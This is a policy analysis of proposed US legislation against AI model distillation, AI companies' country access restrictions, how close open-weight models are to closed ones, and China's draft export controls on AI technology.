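The BLADE Act would punish people for what they do with a model. The Senate text defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized taking of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The attacker must also have evaded an access control, used false credentials or broken terms of service that forbid such training. Officials could infer that purpose from patterns such as many accounts acting together or activity that matches a rival model's development schedule. Training that the model's owner allows would remain legal.

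The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to identify attackers, and would then publish a list of them. Within 210 days BIS would have to put them on the Entity List, along with any subsidiaries in which they owned at least 50 percent. The president would also have to freeze their US assets and forbid Americans to deal with them, with exceptions for food, medicine and humanitarian aid. AI companies could voluntarily share evidence with the department in confidence.

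The sanctions would hurt a company such as Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude on a large scale, much more than the Entity List would. US rules already restrict the chips Alibaba can buy, but its shares trade in New York, and a ban on dealings with Americans would do it enormous damage. The president could waive the penalties by certifying to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest, and would be tempted to do so during trade talks with China. The bill would add little to existing sanctions against an attacker in North Korea.

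Under the bill, a foreign account seller could also face sanctions for knowingly helping someone in China or Russia use a closed model that its developer doesn't offer there, even if the buyer only wanted help with homework. Whether a sale is an offense would therefore depend partly on where the developer chooses to offer its model. If Anthropic began offering Claude in Russia, selling a Claude account there would no longer be an offense under this part of the bill. Sales to Iran wouldn't be covered unless the Commerce Department had designated the country.

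The text protects services that disguise a user's location so that people can get online and express themselves freely, which should cover most VPNs. Commerce would look only for sellers who are themselves "persons of concern", so it would probably miss an independent reseller in Vietnam with no Chinese or Russian ties and no part in distillation.

### The companies' own country lists

The leading American developers mostly choose not to serve China and Russia, even where it would be legal. The table shows their policies in 2025.

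| Company | China | Russia | Iran and North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not offered | Not offered | Not offered |
| OpenAI | Not offered directly | Not offered | Not offered |
| Google (Gemini) | Not offered | Not offered | Not offered |
| Microsoft | OpenAI models for business customers, hosted outside mainland China | New sales suspended since March 2022 | Not offered |

Microsoft is the main exception. In June 2024, OpenAI told developers it would block API traffic from unsupported countries, including China. Microsoft said its own service would continue for eligible Chinese customers. That October, Microsoft cut off individual accounts in China but kept serving businesses. For a while, a company in Shanghai could lawfully use an OpenAI model through Microsoft that it couldn't get from OpenAI.

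The companies have several reasons to restrict access more than the law requires. They want to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on their models' outputs. In Russia, a customer or its bank may be under sanctions. Serving the public in China would require approval from Chinese regulators, who expect chatbots to follow political rules and block ChatGPT. Anthropic has the broadest restrictions because it also bars companies controlled by Chinese owners, wherever those companies are located.

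Companies can enforce these lists by checking a customer's internet address, the country code of their phone number and the bank that issued their card. In April 2025 OpenAI also began asking some developers for government identification before they could use its most advanced models through the API. Each document could verify only one organization every 90 days, which makes it harder to open accounts in bulk. These checks make evasion slightly harder, but a VPN can disguise the internet address, and resellers can supply the phone number, card and identification. State bodies and large laboratories can pay for these workarounds, as the Iranian institutions that gained access to Claude did.

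Restrictions on access do more harm to people with fewer resources. OpenAI and Anthropic have excluded Hong Kong as well as mainland China from their services, although Hong Kong's internet is much more open. A Russian doctor who opposes the war loses access along with the defense ministry. Companies have not offered their services in Iran, even though the Treasury's general license may already cover some uses of a chatbot.

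One advantage of company lists over law is that a developer can change its list in a day and make exceptions for a hospital or a human rights group. But nobody outside the company has a right to appeal its decisions, and the company may care more about avoiding legal trouble than about losing a few thousand customers in Isfahan.

Access restrictions also send business to Chinese competitors. After OpenAI's 2024 announcement, Alibaba, Baidu and the Beijing startup Zhipu offered free usage to developers who were about to lose access.

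### Models that anyone can download

Published software is generally outside the EAR, so a programmer in Moscow can download an American open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and no one needs an export license. US controls have even less reach over Chinese models, since the developer, the file and the user may all be outside the United States. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that controls can work only at certain chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious chokepoint, because a downloaded model is useless without hardware to run it.

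The best downloadable models are now close to the best that American companies sell. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated from benchmark scores that on December 3, 2026, the leading downloadable model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI (2026) estimated a larger gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

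Benchmarks may overstate the ability of a model whose developers trained it with the tests in mind. The comparison also leaves out models that American companies use internally but haven't released, so Chinese developers are more than three months behind the most advanced models. For users in Russia, though, the comparison with public models is the relevant one, because they couldn't have bought the unreleased models anyway.

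Running a large model takes more hardware than running one small enough for a gaming card, but not a great deal more. A model with a trillion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so each of the 1,111 servers that went from India to Russia in 2024 could hold a copy if it had all eight GPUs. Russia would struggle to train such a model in a reasonable time, but it could run one for many thousands of people.

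Denying Russia American models therefore sets it back a few months in most uses. Russian companies have the engineers and the hardware to adapt Chinese models, and Yandex has already done so. Iran has fewer known chips, but its companies can adapt smaller models or, if Chinese providers let them, pay to use larger ones on Chinese servers. North Korea's hackers need only enough computing power for themselves, and many work from China, where good models are easy to get.

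A delay of a few months can still be valuable if a new model has a dangerous ability that no downloadable model has. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. If North Korean hackers have to wait six months for something comparable, banks and power companies can use the time to find and repair their own flaws. This is a good reason to restrict a few models to trusted partners for a limited period, whoever the excluded users are, but a much weaker reason to withhold ordinary chatbots from everyone in Iran for years. In the June case, if Anthropic's tests were right, the ability that alarmed the government was already available in Kimi K2.7, so the order did not prevent anyone from getting it.

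The gap could widen if American companies got better at stopping distillation. Nobody outside the Chinese laboratories knows how much of their models' quality comes from copying American ones. If much of it does, an effective law against distillation by Chinese laboratories would hold back Russian and Iranian users more than adding their countries to a list of restricted countries.

### China's own export controls

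Russia, Iran and North Korea also depend on Chinese developers continuing to publish their models. On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed restricting exports of AI technology, in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48. The draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalog of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, AI agents and computing clusters, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), 14 of the 40 would be prohibited and 26 restricted.

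China's draft export rules would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The draft excludes technology that is already public, and developers who publish such a model in future would get a license automatically. An American company might therefore have to wait for approval to buy the weights of a large unpublished Chinese model, but a Russian programmer could still download published ones.

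A limit based on parameter count is crude. Many large models, including Sberbank's GigaChat 3 Ultra, use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so two models with the same count can need very different amounts of computing power. A developer near the limit could also stay under it by making the model slightly smaller and training it for longer. The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations was based on the computation used in training, which is harder to reduce without making the model worse.

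Comments on the draft closed on November 15. Under an interim requirement in force since the day of the announcement, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies. The requirement covers sales of the technology, licenses for its use abroad and changes that put its owner under foreign control. The last of these would probably include a startup that moved its business to Singapore, as Manus did. The rules don't clearly cover a foreigner who only sends questions to a model on a Chinese server.

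China's proposal has no list of adversaries, and Yicai Global reports that it is not directed at any specific country. But companies must state the destination, recipient and intended use when they register, so officials will be able to see where demand for Chinese AI comes from. They could then treat a buyer in Russia differently from one in the United States without announcing a policy.

Automatic licenses would also give Beijing a simple way to stop future releases, because officials could make developers apply for approval instead. Russia, Iran and North Korea would keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind each month. A Chinese decision to stop releases would affect their access to advanced AI more than anything in the American bills on models.
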